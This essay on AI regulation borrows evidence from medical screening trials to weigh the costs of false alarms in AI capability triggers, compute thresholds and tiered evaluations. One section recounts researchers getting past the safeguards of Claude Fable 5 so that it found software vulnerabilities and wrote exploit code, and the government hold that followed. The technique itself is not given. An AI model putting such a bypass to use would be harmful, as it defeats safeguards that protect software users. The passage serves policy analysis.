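If regulators fully evaluate every very large model, evaluators will spend much of their time on models that turn out to be harmless. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what follows an alarm, since a week of tests is a far smaller burden than taking a product off the market. Medical researchers have counted the appointments, biopsies and money that false alarms use up, and have checked whether patients come back for the next round of screening. An AI regulator can use their figures to decide which effects to look for.

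### False alarms over ten years of mammograms

Women in screening programmes have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every year or two for decades, so even a low error rate adds up. The University of Washington's *Breast cancer screening exams produce high level of false positive results* (1998) describes a study in which Joann Elmore and colleagues reviewed ten years of records for 2,400 women in a large health plan. The women had a median of four mammograms, and 23.8% had at least one false positive. For women who have ten mammograms, the team estimated the risk of at least one false positive at 49.1%, according to *Mammography the frightening risk of false positive results*.

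False alarms from mammograms and physical breast examinations together led to 870 outpatient appointments, 539 further mammograms, 186 ultrasound scans, 188 biopsies and one hospital stay. For every $100 the health plan spent on screening, it spent another $33 investigating false positives.

Daniel Kopans of Massachusetts General Hospital objected that the study defined a false positive too broadly. California Healthline's *Mammograms* cites his point that the risk of a false positive leading to a biopsy was less than one in five after ten mammograms. The objection is reasonable because an extra X-ray is a much smaller burden than a biopsy.

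Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, estimated the two risks separately, using almost three million mammograms from 903,495 women at 126 American facilities. They counted a recall for further tests as false if the woman had no cancer diagnosis within a year and before her next screening. They also compared ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version.

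| Schedule | Method | At least one false recall in ten years | At least one false biopsy recommendation in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | Digital | 56.3% | 11.7% |
| Every year | Tomosynthesis | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| Every two years | Digital | 38.1% | 6.7% |
| Every two years | Tomosynthesis | 35.7% | 6.6% |

Less frequent screening reduced false alarms more than the better machine did. The risk of a false recall from one annual digital mammogram was 8.2%. If false recalls were independent from one mammogram to the next, the risk of at least one in ten mammograms would be 1 − 0.918^10, or about 57%, close to the study's estimate.

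The invented AI trigger in the earlier worked example flags 8% of harmless models. If its errors were independent, a developer that released ten harmless models would also have a 57% chance of at least one false alarm. But a compute trigger's errors are not independent, because a company that trains very large models exceeds the cut-off every time and a small company never does. The false alarms therefore fall repeatedly on the same few developers, which can at least plan for them.

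Most false alarms in the study ended without a biopsy. Of the digital mammograms, 9.0% led to a false recall but only 1.2% to a false biopsy recommendation. Radiologists sort findings into categories, from "probably benign" to "highly suggestive of cancer", and reserve biopsy for the more suspicious ones. An AI regulator could grade its alarms in the same way and report how many false ones led to a few extra tests and how many delayed a release.

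### Whether patients return after a false alarm

A false alarm can also make a programme less effective in later rounds. *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, 2024) summarises a study of more than 3.5 million mammograms from over a million American women. After a correct negative result, 77% of the women came back for screening within 30 months. After a false positive that led to a recommendation for biopsy, 67% did. Among women whose doctors asked them to return in six months for a follow-up, 61% came back for routine screening, and the figure fell to 56% if this happened at two screenings in a row.

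Among women whose false alarm required only more imaging within a few weeks, 75% returned, almost the same share as among those with a negative result, according to Cancer Health. A long wait for an answer therefore seems to discourage women from returning more than a biopsy does. The study was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

Many women return for screening after a false alarm. *Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result* (Squillace, Pizzi and colleagues, 2021) found that 80.2% of 4,847 women with a false positive in a Bologna programme attended the next round. But *Breast Cancer in Asia* reports that China discontinued an organised breast screening programme because of high false positive rates and a shortage of money.

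Women who skip later screening after a false alarm have more reason than most to attend. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*, a Swedish study of 497,343 women, found that 11.3% of those with a false positive developed breast cancer over the next 20 years, compared with 7.3% of the others. A false positive can still indicate a higher future risk. The same may be true of AI. If a flagged model falls just short of a dangerous capability, the developer's next model may well have it, so a regulator should keep a record of the alarm.

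### HIV tests for couples in Illinois

In 1987 Illinois passed a law requiring both members of a couple to take an HIV test, at their own expense, in the 30 days before applying for a marriage licence. *Mandatory Premarital HIV Testing*, Ranelli's 2003 report for the Connecticut legislature, cites Turnock and Kelly's 1989 finding that 70,846 people took the test in the first six months and eight were positive.

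The tests cost an estimated $2.5 million, which is only about $35 a person but $312,000 for each infection found. The state health department's ordinary counselling and testing programme found infections for $2,000 each. A simple formula explains how a cheap test can become so expensive:

cost per case found = cost per test / (base rate × sensitivity)

The department's programme reached people at higher risk, so it needed far fewer tests to find each infection. Infection was very rare among couples applying for a marriage licence, so a more accurate test would hardly have changed the result.

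The law also deterred people from marrying in Illinois. The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Test Rule Brings 14% Drop in Illinois Marriages* attributed a fall in weddings to the rule, and Ranelli notes that neighbouring states issued more licences over the same period. Petersen, White and colleagues (1990) found falls of 9% in Louisiana and 16% in Illinois, the two states with compulsory tests. Money was probably not the main reason, because marrying in another state could cost more than the test. One explanation in the Los Angeles Times was that couples were afraid of AIDS and preferred to avoid the subject. Louisiana repealed its law after six months, and Illinois repealed its own in September 1989.

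Most of the cost in Illinois fell on people who tested negative. False positives were a smaller problem, since only eight people tested positive at all. A coverage trigger for AI can avoid this if the first-stage test costs almost nothing. A compute threshold comes close, because developers already know roughly how much computation they use. A law that required a full capability evaluation of every public model would repeat the Illinois mistake on a larger scale. Developers might also release their models elsewhere, just as the couples went elsewhere to marry.

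Texas was more cautious. Its law would have made the tests compulsory only if the share of the general population with HIV reached 0.83%. The share never got that high, and the state repealed the law in 1989. An AI law could similarly require evaluations of smaller models only when there is evidence that dangerous ones have become common enough. Regulators would first need a way to estimate how common dangerous models are, such as evaluating a random sample of small models.

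### Four costs of a false alarm about an AI model

False alarms in medicine have four effects: a follow-up test, any harm from that test, delay and anxiety, and lost trust in the programme. Each has a counterpart in AI.

Follow-up testing of a flagged model takes skilled people's time, both from the evaluators who design and run the tests and from the developer's staff who help them. Public estimates of the total cost are scarce, and the developers who know most about it have a stake in what the figure is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and a large amount of computing power for government tests, but does not give the cost of either.

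Suppose, for illustration, that a full evaluation costs $1 million. In the earlier example, 1,000 models produced 88 alarms, 79 of them false. Evaluators would spend $79 million on harmless models, and the total cost would be about $9.8 million for each of the nine dangerous models that the trigger caught. A single successful attack on critical infrastructure could cost far more. However, the regulator may run out of qualified staff before it runs out of money.

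Follow-up can also do harm. A biopsy can cause pain, infection and scarring, and some women in ovarian screening had surgery because of a false positive. Evaluating an AI model can expose the developer's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to a model's internals, its training process and the company's internal records. Each additional person with this access increases the risk of theft.

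The paper recommends precautions, such as showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers. Some of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would stand to gain from more auditing. Still, the damage from a leak after a false alarm is mostly commercial. If the model really is harmless, a thief can't do severe harm with its weights, although stolen training methods might help someone build a more dangerous model.

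Delay could be the largest cost. Patients worry while they wait for a biopsy result, but a developer waiting for permission to release a model loses revenue, and its customers go without a useful product. If each of the 79 false alarms in the example also led to a hold costing $50 million, another invented figure, the total cost would rise from $79 million to just over $4 billion. But an alarm doesn't have to delay a release. Developers can predict before training whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, so evaluators can prepare early and do much of their work before the planned release date.

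Lost trust is harder to measure. Officials who have seen nine false alarms in a row may pay less attention to the tenth alarm. False alarms may also lead developers to leave a voluntary programme, as they lead some women to stop attending screening. If the developers of a fifth of all dangerous models stayed out, a test with a sensitivity of 0.90 would catch only 72% of all dangerous models. The US scheme may lose fewer developers than its legal form suggests. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Developers who feel they have no choice will keep taking part, but they may share no more information than they have to.

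### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the Fable release several times beforehand and had heard no objection.

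Two days later, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called officials. On the evening of 12 June the government placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

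The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day after an absence of more than 18 days. Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

The two sides disagree about whether the alarm justified the response. Anthropic accepts that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. But it says several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. A source familiar with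 the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated, and that the hold would never have happened if the company had fixed it or paused access.

None of this shows that the hold was a false positive. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. If danger is defined by capability, the alarm was therefore about a dangerous model. The dispute was over whether the safeguards kept users from accessing that capability. The model's return does not show that they did, because Anthropic had by then added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding resembles overdiagnosis, because the bypass was real but gave users nothing they could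 not get from other models.

The hold did harm, whatever the verdict. Members of the public lost a product they had just started to use, and many of Anthropic's foreign-born employees needed the models for their work. Some of the harm has continued since the models returned. Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so an alarm about one model has led to more false alarms for users. The company had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, to miss fewer harmful ones.

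The government also acted in a different order from a screening programme. A woman with a suspicious mammogram has further tests before surgery. In June the government restricted the models and then spent about two weeks examining them with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Acting first can be right in an emergency, since a dangerous model can do harm while evaluators are still testing it. But a regulator that plans to do this should decide in advance what evidence justifies a hold and how quickly the confirmatory test must follow.

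Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker would need and how easily others could find it. Like the radiologists' categories, the scale could reserve the most disruptive response for the most serious findings. But the companies drafting it would be subject to it, so a regulator should not leave the cut-offs to them.

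### The argument that screening for rare threats backfires

Vera Wilde, who writes the newsletter wildetruth, argues in *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?* that mass screening, however well designed, is bound to fail when the problem is rare, the results remain uncertain and the follow-up does harm. Her examples include lie detectors, mammography and software that checks students' essays for plagiarism. She cites the statistician Stephen Fienberg, who wrote about lie detectors for the US National Academy of Sciences and concluded that they offer an unacceptable choice between too many false positives and too many false negatives. An agency looking for a few spies among thousands of loyal employees can set a strict cut-off and accuse many innocent people, or set a lenient one and miss most of the spies.

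The argument is strong when a programme tests millions of people. Suppose a test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92 screens a million people, 100 of whom are a threat. It catches 90 of them and raises almost 80,000 false alarms. If each alarm leads to an interrogation or a lost job, the programme may well do more harm than the threat. Investigators may also be unable to clear the innocent, since a second interview does not prove that someone is not a spy.

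Very few AI models are large enough to need this kind of attention. At the same error rate, testing the 33 models on Epoch AI's list trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would raise fewer than three false alarms if one of them were dangerous. Testing the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP would raise about 26. An authority can investigate 26 models individually, and an evaluation does far less harm to a developer than an accusation of spying does to an employee.

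Wilde also conflates two problems. The first is that when a condition is rare, most alarms are false. The second is that moving a test's cut-off reduces either false positives or false negatives at the expense of the other, though a better test can reduce both. Wilde accepts that better tests exist and discusses a Danish simulation in which an algorithm took over some decisions about antibiotics for urinary infections. It reduced unnecessary prescriptions by 15% to 20% without leaving more infections untreated.

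But her point about uncertainty still applies to AI. The Danish researchers could check every decision against a laboratory result that arrived about three days later. Evaluators of AI models have no such result to wait for, so in this respect they are more like lie-detector examiners. A confirmatory evaluation may leave a model under suspicion without settling whether it is dangerous. If the developer then has to hold the model back until someone proves it safe, a few false alarms could become very expensive.

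The argument would also regain much of its force if regulators extended full evaluations to the thousands of smaller models, or to every modified copy of a large one. Developers already do one form of mass screening, using classifiers like Anthropic's to check users' requests for signs of a cyberattack. Most of the requests they flag may well be harmless. This screening remains tolerable because the follow-up is mild. When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a request, an older model answers it instead.

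## What medical trials show about adding a second test

Doctors usually reduce false alarms by testing again before they treat anyone. Researchers have measured the benefits and drawbacks of the second test, mostly in cancer trials with tens of thousands of participants. Nobody has run such a trial on AI models, so the medical results are the best evidence of how tiered screening performs. Regulators can't reuse the accuracy figures, which are specific to each test and disease, but they can see which designs missed real cases and why.

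### A blood test before an ultrasound scan

The clearest comparison comes from the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS). Between 2001 and 2005, researchers randomly assigned 202,638 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74 to three groups. Half had no screening, and a quarter had a yearly ultrasound scan of the ovaries. The remaining quarter had a yearly blood test for CA125, a protein that often rises in women with ovarian cancer, and had a scan only if the blood test suggested a high risk. The researchers interpreted the blood test with an algorithm that compared each woman's CA125 with her earlier results.

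*Sensitivity and specificity of multimodal and ultrasound screening for ovarian cancer* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of the first round of screening. Its accuracy figures describe each strategy as a whole, up to the decision to operate.

| First round | Blood test, then ultrasound | Ultrasound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 50,078 | 48,230 |
| Women who needed a repeat test | 8.7% | 12.0% |
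| Women who needed clinical assessment | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Women who had surgery | 97 | 845 |
| Cancers found | 42 | 45 |
| Cancers missed (diagnosed in the following year) | 5 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 43.3% | 5.3% |
| Operations per cancer found | 2.3 | 18.8 |

Doctors found almost the same number of cancers in both groups, but operated on nearly nine times as many women in the ultrasound group. Many women of this age have harmless growths on or near the ovaries, and ultrasound shows them. In the blood-test group, few women had a scan, so doctors found few of these growths. Ultrasound alone also found more borderline tumours (20, compared with 8), which are less aggressive than invasive cancers. For the main type of invasive cancer, surgeons performed about three operations per case found after the blood test and about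 35 after ultrasound alone.

Most of the improvement came from repeat testing. In the blood-test group, 4,355 women needed a repeat test, but only 167 went on to a clinical assessment. This pattern continued over the following years. *Screening for Ovarian Cancer* (Henderson, Webber and Sawaya, 2018) reports that about 44% of the women in this group had at least one false positive on the blood test during the trial. Only 1.0% of the group had an operation that found no cancer, according to *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial* (Jacobs, Menon and colleagues, 2016).

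A second test normally reduces sensitivity, but this sequence did not find fewer cancers than ultrasound alone. The first-round difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. Over all rounds, Jacobs and colleagues put sensitivity at 84% for the sequence and 73% for ultrasound alone. Ultrasound detected 75.0% of the main invasive cancers in the first round but only 61.5% in later rounds, according to *Performance Characteristics of the Ultrasound Strategy during Incidence Screening*. A first round probably includes many tumours that have been growing for a long time and are easier to see. A regulator who checks a trigger against models already known to be dangerous could similarly overestimate its sensitivity.

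The trial also suggests how to order the tests. A benchmark of hacking questions may raise many false alarms, as the ultrasound scan did, because many harmless models can answer such questions well. Evaluators would therefore do better to use it only on models above a compute threshold than on every model. But the British sequence worked because the blood test missed few cancers, and nobody knows whether a compute threshold would miss few dangerous models.

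### Referral after either test

The ovarian part of the American Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) trial used the same two tests but combined them differently. Researchers offered half of the 78,216 women a CA125 blood test with a fixed cut-off every year for six years, and an ultrasound scan every year for the first four. Henderson and colleagues explain that an abnormal result on either test was enough for a referral, which makes this an any-positive rule.

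*Ovarian cancer screening in the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) cancer screening trial* (Buys, Partridge and colleagues, 2005) reports first-round results for 28,816 women. Invasive cancer was found in 3.7% of women with an abnormal blood test, 1.0% of those with an abnormal scan, and 23.5% of those with both. These percentages and the total of 20 invasive cancers can be used to estimate roughly what each screening rule would have flagged.

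| Rule for flagging a woman | Women flagged | Invasive cancers among them | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal blood test | 402 | About 15 | 3.7% |
| Abnormal ultrasound | 1,338 | About 13 | 1.0% |
| Either abnormal (the trial's rule) | About 1,700 | 20 | About 1.2% |
| Both abnormal | About 34 | About 8 | 23.5% |

If the doctors had referred only women with two abnormal results, they would have flagged about 34 women instead of 1,700, but they would have missed about 12 of the 20 cancers. The British sequence did not miss cancers on this scale, partly because its doctors repeated unclear tests before deciding. Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021), in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*, also credit the algorithm, which they say detects cancer earlier and with greater sensitivity than a single CA125 cut-off. The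 number of cases missed by adding a second test therefore depends heavily on how good the first test is, and two mediocre tests in sequence produce few false alarms but miss most cases.

The any-positive rule had its own harms. *Effect of screening on ovarian cancer mortality* (Buys, Partridge and colleagues, 2011) reports that 3,285 women had false positive results over the whole American trial. Of these, 1,080 had surgery, and 163 (15%) of those who did had at least one serious complication. In the British trial, about 3% of unnecessary operations led to complications. The two trials may have counted complications differently, but they also organised follow-up differently. American doctors managed abnormal results as they saw fit, while the British researchers ran the screening centrally, with set steps for each abnormality. California's AI law resembles the American arrangement because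 it leaves confirmatory testing to each developer.

### Three HIV tests instead of two

The World Health Organization (WHO) wants at least 99% of HIV diagnoses to be correct. It used to accept two consecutive reactive (positive) tests in places where at least 5% of people tested had HIV, and it asked for three elsewhere. In its 2019 guidelines, it encouraged countries to move to three tests as the share of people testing positive fell below 5%. That share was falling in many countries because more people with HIV already knew they had it and were on treatment, so the people still coming for tests were less likely to have it.

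The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why 5% prevalence is a sensible threshold for switching between two and three tests. Suppose each test detects 99% of infections and wrongly reacts in 2% of uninfected people, and the tests make their errors independently. Each reactive result then multiplies the odds of infection by 49.5. If 5% of the people tested have HIV, 99.2% of those with two reactive results are infected, which just meets the WHO standard. If only 1% have HIV, the figure falls to 96.1%, so about one diagnosis in 26 is wrong. Requiring a third reactive result reduces this to about one in 1,200.

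The calculation is optimistic because tests can share a weakness. If a substance in a person's blood causes a false positive on one test, it may cause one on a similar test too. Laboratories therefore try to combine tests that don't react to the same interfering substances. Evaluators of AI models should do the same, since a second set of multiple-choice questions would probably repeat the mistakes of the first. A simulated attack would add more information.

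A careful sequence of tests can be extremely specific. In the 1980s the US Army tested all applicants for military service for HIV. Its laboratories repeated each reactive test, then used a different, more specific test to confirm the result. In *Measurement of the False Positive Rate in a Screening Program for Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infections* (1988), Burke and colleagues studied applicants from areas where HIV was very rare, so that false positives would stand out, and found one among 135,187 people. At that error rate, more than 90% of positive results would have been correct even among the Illinois couples, only about one in 9,000 of whom tested positive.

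The number of tests an AI model needs could depend on its group in the same way. One good evaluation may be enough for the largest models if dangerous ones are common among them. A regulator who also screened thousands of smaller models would need two or three evaluations that fail in different ways before acting on an alarm about one of those models.

### An "indeterminate" result in lung screening

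A test can have a third category of result besides positive and negative. Two large trials of lung cancer screening show how much difference this can make.

The American National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) recruited 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked heavily. One group had three yearly CT scans, which show the lungs in cross-section, and the other had chest X-rays. Radiologists called a scan positive if it showed a nodule (a small lump) at least 4 mm across. About 24% of participants had a positive result, and 96.4% of those results were false, according to *Early Detection of Lung Cancer*. But *Screening for lung cancer with Low-Dose Computed Tomography* reports 20% fewer lung cancer deaths in the CT group than in the X-ray group.

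In NELSON, a Dutch and Belgian lung cancer screening trial, radiologists measured the volume of each nodule and classified the scan as negative, indeterminate or positive. People with an indeterminate result had another scan about three months later to see whether the nodule had grown. *Short-term health-related quality of life consequences in a lung cancer CT screening trial* reports that doctors told these people that small abnormalities of this kind were common and usually harmless, and that they needed no other tests for the moment.

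de Koning, van der Aalst and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced lung-cancer mortality with volume CT screening in a randomized trial*, report the results for men. Of 22,600 scans, 9.2% were indeterminate at first. After the repeat scans, only 2.1% were positive, and 43.5% of those positives were cancer. The first round was the hardest, with 19.7% of scans indeterminate. In later rounds the share fell to between 1.9% and 6.7%, partly because radiologists could compare each scan with an earlier one.

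*Lung cancer in the emergency department* contrasts NELSON's false positive rate of 1.2% with 24% in the American trial and concludes that the difference removes any doubt about the benefit of screening. This comparison overstates NELSON's advantage because the American figure counts people flagged by a scan before any follow-up, while NELSON's counts scans that were still positive after the repeat. If every indeterminate scan in NELSON had counted as an alarm, between 8% and 10% of its alarms would have been correct. The repeat scan therefore seems to explain most, but not all, of the improvement.

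Other differences explain the rest. NELSON recruited somewhat younger people who had smoked less, measured volume instead of diameter, used newer scanners and left longer gaps between rounds. According to *Recommendations for Implementing Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose Computed Tomography in Europe*, later analyses suggested that the American trial could have reduced false positives by raising its cut-off to 6 mm or even 8 mm. The NELSON sequence also missed cancers in 44 men, who developed the disease between rounds, so it caught about 82% of the cancers that screening could have found.

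AI evaluators need an indeterminate category because many of their results will be unclear. A model may complete most steps of a simulated attack but fail at the last one, or do well only after expert help. If the regulator allows only two answers, evaluators have to call such a model safe or dangerous without good grounds. For example, when Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous capability in Claude Opus 4, it treated the result as positive.

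But evaluators can't copy the three-month wait. It helps in lung screening because a cancerous nodule grows, unlike a scar. A finished model's weights don't change, so repeating the test three months later would give much the same result. An indeterminate result should therefore lead to a different test, such as one with better tools, more attempts or further training to bring out the ability. The wait was also safe because small nodules seldom become deadly within three months, whereas a released model could do harm within days. A model with an indeterminate result should stay unreleased, or available only to a few users, until the follow-up is complete. The regulator should set a deadline for that follow-up, or the indeterminate category could be used to postpone difficult decisions indefinitely.

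### An MRI scan before a prostate biopsy

In the lung trials, the second test mainly reduced false positives. Swedish researchers have used a second test in prostate screening to reduce overdiagnosis. Doctors screen for prostate cancer by measuring PSA, a protein made by the prostate, in the blood. A high level used to lead straight to a systematic biopsy, in which a doctor takes tissue samples from across the prostate. These biopsies find many small cancers that would never have caused harm.

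The GÖTEBORG-2 trial invited men aged 50 to 60 to have a PSA test, and those with a level of at least 3 ng/mL had an MRI scan. In one group, all the men who were scanned then had a systematic biopsy, whatever the scan showed, with extra samples from any suspicious area. In the other group, doctors sampled only suspicious areas, so men with a clear scan had no biopsy.

The scan halved overdiagnosis. The review *Targeted Prostate Biopsy* reports that doctors diagnosed clinically insignificant cancers, which are unlikely to cause harm, in 0.6% of men in the MRI-targeted group and 1.2% in the systematic group. They also diagnosed 19% fewer significant cancers in the MRI-targeted group, although this difference could be due to chance. In *Prostate cancer screening with PSA and MRI followed by targeted biopsy only*, Hugosson, Månsson and colleagues (2022) found ten significant cancers that only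 the systematic biopsy had detected. All ten were of intermediate risk, and most were small enough to monitor rather than treat immediately. The researchers concluded that the drawback of the new method was a delayed diagnosis for a small proportion of patients.

The results after four years were similar. *Results after four years of screening for prostate cancer* (Hugosson, 2024) reports a 16% reduction in significant cancers, again within the range of chance. Doctors had found 15 advanced or high-risk cancers in the MRI-targeted group and 23 in the systematic group. Each group had about 6,600 men, according to The ASCO Post. If the scan had let many dangerous cancers grow unnoticed, the MRI-targeted group should have had more advanced cases. The numbers are small, though, and four years is short for a disease that often develops slowly.

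The researchers could count the ten delayed cases only because they took biopsies from men with clear scans in the other group. An AI regulator will not find such misses if it never evaluates models that the second test has cleared. The delay was tolerable because the men had further chances of a diagnosis. *Ongoing and completed clinical trials on prostate cancer screening using MRI* explains that the trial invites men without a cancer diagnosis back after two to eight years, depending on their PSA. A developer cannot withhold a model's weights after publishing them, even if a later test finds that the model is dangerous.

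Powell, Kim and Haslam (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and magnetic resonance imaging may not make cancer screening better*, criticise this kind of sequence in STHLM3-MRI, another Swedish trial that used MRI after a PSA test. Most of their argument also applies to GÖTEBORG-2. They object that a tumour's appearance under the microscope doesn't show whether finding it helps the patient. In an analogy they take from Welch, one of the researchers who studied thyroid cancer in South Korea, turtles are cancers that will never cause harm, birds have already spread and will kill the patient whenever doctors find them, and rabbits are dangerous but still treatable. Screening helps only with the rabbits, so a new method could find more "significant" cancers without finding more of the ones that screening helps with.

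They also argue that the grades from the two kinds of biopsy are not comparable. Pathologists grade a prostate cancer by how abnormal its cells look. In a targeted biopsy, doctors aim the needle at the most suspicious area and are more likely to hit the worst part of the tumour, so the same cancer may receive a higher grade than it would from a systematic biopsy. Doctors used systematic biopsies to learn what each grade means for survival, so those meanings may not apply to grades from targeted biopsies.

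Both objections apply to AI. Screening is most useful for dangerous models that their developers can still restrict or make safer. It is less useful for models whose abilities are already freely available (the turtles) or whose weights have already been stolen (the birds). Better elicitation could cause a problem similar to the one with grades. If evaluators learn to bring out more of a model's ability, scores will rise even if models stay the same, and a threshold set under the old method will flag models that are less dangerous than those it flagged before. Evaluators would have to retest some older models with the new method to see how much scores have risen.

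Powell and colleagues want new trials that compare both methods with no screening and measure deaths and quality of life. GÖTEBORG-2 partly addresses their criticism by showing roughly what a clear scan misses. It has not yet shown whether men in either group live longer.

### Similar accuracy, different effects on deaths

Neither strategy in the British ovarian trial saved a detectable number of lives. Menon and colleagues followed the women for a median of 16.3 years and found that 0.6% of each group had died of ovarian or tubal cancer. There were 296 deaths among 50,625 women who had the blood test first, 291 among 50,623 who had ultrasound alone, and 619 among 101,314 who had no screening. The American trial also found no detectable benefit, with 118 deaths in the screened group and 100 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

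Screening with the blood test did lead to earlier diagnoses. Compared with the unscreened group, these women had 47% more cancers at stage I, the earliest, and 24.5% fewer at stage IV, when the disease has spread furthest. But the number of stage III cancers, which are also very deadly, hardly changed, so stages III and IV together fell by only about 10%. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis of breast screening trials in which deaths did not fall unless late-stage cancers fell by at least that much. Overdiagnosis is an unlikely explanation, since about 1% of women in every group were diagnosed with ovarian or tubal cancer. The researchers think the cancers caught earlier were probably aggressive ones that the available treatments couldn't cure.

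Earlier results from the same trial had looked more hopeful. In 2016, after about 11 years, deaths were 15% lower in the blood-test group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jacobs and colleagues then left out women who probably already had cancer when the trial began and estimated a 28% reduction after the seventh year. They called the results encouraging but said firm conclusions would need longer follow-up. Five years later the overall reduction had shrunk to 4%, well within the range of chance. Menon had stock in the company that licensed the blood-test algorithm, so reporting this result went against her financial interest.

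NELSON's positive predictive value was 43.5%, almost the same as the 43.3% of the British blood-test strategy in its first round, and both caught more than 80% of cancers. Yet de Koning and colleagues found 24% fewer lung cancer deaths among the men screened in NELSON. More than half of the lung cancers that screening detected were at stage I, when surgeons can often remove the tumour. Unlike the British strategy, NELSON found the disease at a stage when treatment made enough difference.

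The newest large trial also had a disappointing result. In NHS-Galleri, about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England gave blood samples, and researchers tested half of the samples with Galleri, which looks for signs of many cancers at once. The test's positive results were reliable by the usual measures. *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that about half of the people with a positive result had cancer, and that fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer had a false positive. But the test flagged only about a third of the people who had cancer.

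The trial missed its main target of reducing cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV. The tested group had fewer stage IV cancers and more at stages I and II, but stages III and IV together showed no difference. *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that an editorial published with the results in September 2026 judged the test not ready for use across the population. The researchers are still collecting data, and stage at diagnosis is only a substitute for survival. However, half of the test's positive results are correct, and it has not yet been shown to help the people who take it.

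An AI regulator could make the same mistake by counting flagged models and treating the total as a measure of safety. Finding a dangerous model earlier prevents harm only if the developer can respond effectively. There are too few large models for a trial like the British one, but a regulator can test the developer's response separately. After an evaluation flags a model, independent testers could try to get past the developer's new safeguards and steal the weights from a protected copy of its systems. If they succeed easily, a more accurate screening test would do little good until the developer fixes those weaknesses.

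## Choosing the cheap first test and setting its cut-off

A first-stage test for AI models should miss few dangerous ones, just as the blood test in the British ovarian trial missed few cancers. False alarms matter less because the confirmatory evaluation can rule them out.

The test must also be cheap enough to apply to every model, early enough to leave time for an evaluation before release, and hard to game. Gaming isn't a concern when screening for tumours, but a developer can find out the cut-off and may design a model to stay below it. Training compute is cheap to measure and available early, but recent changes in how developers train models have probably increased the number of dangerous models that a compute cut-off misses.

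### Measuring compute before a model exists

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of compute as a trigger. It was written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position. Heim, one of the four people who wrote it, also proposed the "initial filter" with Koessler, so the two papers are not independent.

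A developer can calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and the share of the top speed that the chips actually reached. It can also calculate compute from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

During training, processing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the model afterwards takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

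Across 23 models, estimates from the hardware and design methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This difference is small compared with the tenfold gap between the cut-offs in European and American law, but it could change the result for a model close to a cut-off. Erben and colleagues would therefore require developers to report both estimates and would use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

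They also estimate that, one to three weeks before the main training run starts, a developer can be confident of exceeding a threshold. The run usually takes two to six months, so a regulator notified at the start has months to prepare an evaluation.

### How closely compute tracks capability

The main evidence for compute as a proxy comes from scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The best-known pattern is that a model's error in predicting the next word of a text falls smoothly as compute rises. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models that shows this trend.

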